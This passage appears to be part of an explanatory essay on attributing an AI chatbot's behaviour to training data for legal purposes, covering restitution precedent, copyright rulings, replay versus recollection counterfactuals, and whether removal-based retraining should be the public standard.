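Courts have faced a similar problem when many people contribute to one loss. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a victim of abuse suffered losses because a great many people possessed images of it, and no single possessor's conduct made a measurable difference. The US Supreme Court held that restitution should reflect each defendant's "relative role in the causal process". A defendant can therefore owe a share of the loss without passing the but-for test, but the ruling gives judges only rough guidance for computing that share, not a formula.

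Recent copyright rulings on AI have mostly concerned whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, which doesn't depend on how much one book changed a model's answers. Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, describes two American decisions from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which suggest that such training may be fair use. Anthropic later settled claims in *Bartz* over pirated books for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work. Dividing the money this way doesn't require attribution.

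Some proposals do name a perturbation. *Computational Copyright* (2023) would base music royalties on the training content that causally influenced a generated piece. It defines that influence by retraining on subsets of the data, so claims of influence can be tested. The definition does not determine how to convert the measured effects into shares of the revenue.

### A chatbot that shapes its own later training data

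If the developer trains the chatbot on its own conversations, removing a document also changes the later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, published in April 2026, distinguishes two counterfactuals. *Replay* changes the effect of one example but keeps the later data as recorded. *Recollection* lets the changed model gather new data.

The replay score and the recollected-history score can have opposite signs. Suppose the chatbot's log-odds for the wrong answer start at −1, and the forum post adds 2. The chatbot then usually recommends antibiotics, users correct it, and training on their corrections subtracts 3, which leaves the log-odds at −2. Replay removes the post but keeps the corrections, so the log-odds would be −4 and the post's score is +2. In a recollected history without the post, the chatbot never starts recommending antibiotics and nobody corrects it. The log-odds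 stay at −1, so the post's score is −1, because the post led to corrections that made the final chatbot more accurate.

The paper proves that such reversals can occur even in a two-round task in which a learner chooses between two options and updates on the reward. It also proves that more replay can't, in general, correct the errors of replay, because two environments can give identical results for every possible recorded history and still differ in how they would react to a changed learner.

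Recollection is possible from logs under stricter conditions. The model may affect later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those actions must be known, and the logs must cover what the changed model might do. An analyst can then give more weight to recorded histories that the changed model would have made more likely. A chatbot might meet the first condition if users react only to what it writes. It wouldn't if the developer also used its internal scores to choose training conversations and didn't record how. When the learning rate is small, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the rate, so replay may be good enough for a short update at a low rate.

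The but-for question requires recollection, because it is about what would have happened without the post. Replay suits a narrower question, such as what the post contributed to the parameters given the conversations that did take place. Anyone who reports retraining without the post should also state which later data was used in the retraining.

### Removal as the single public standard

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports a desired claim, even after other methods had given negative results. Different methods can credit very different training data. On a collection of art images, Serrà and colleagues compared the training images that different methods ranked highest for each generated picture. A visual-similarity method and the influence-function method D-TRAK had only 9.8% of their top images in common, against 2% for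 a random choice. A company that switched from one to the other would therefore replace about nine in ten of the images it credited.

The best argument for making removal the single public standard is that opponents can check a removal claim by retraining the model without the data, and courts already make the same kind of comparison. Upweighting scores depend on a damping constant that most judges could not assess, and unlearning scores depend on when the developer stopped the unlearning process.

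But the parties can also influence the result of a removal test. A developer who wants to owe nothing can test one document at a time, because in a large data set nearly every document can be removed without changing the answer. Claimants can pool their documents until removing them all does change it. Someone must also choose the number of training runs and what replaces the removed data. Usually only the developer can afford to retrain a large chatbot, so the party with the most to lose would run the test.

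If removal were the only standard, it would also have the same weakness as the but-for test. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) discusses near access-freeness, a proposed safeguard that compares a model's outputs with those of a model that had no access to a given work. The paper quotes the objection that copying isn't excused because the copier could have copied the same thing from somewhere else, and agrees that a legal defence built on near access-freeness fails. A model that reproduces a poem found on a thousand websites would pass any test that removes one website at a time, because the poem would still be in its training data.

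A court or regulator could prevent shopping around more directly by naming the question, the behaviour measure, the group of documents and the training process before anyone sees a score. It could also require evidence from a smaller model that the chosen method predicts the matching reference. Li and colleagues similarly ask researchers to compare a method only with a reference that has the same specification. Removal would still be the reference for both the but-for question and erasure, since both concern a chatbot that never saw the data. An auditor who wants to know what the finished chatbot responds to today would need a different reference.
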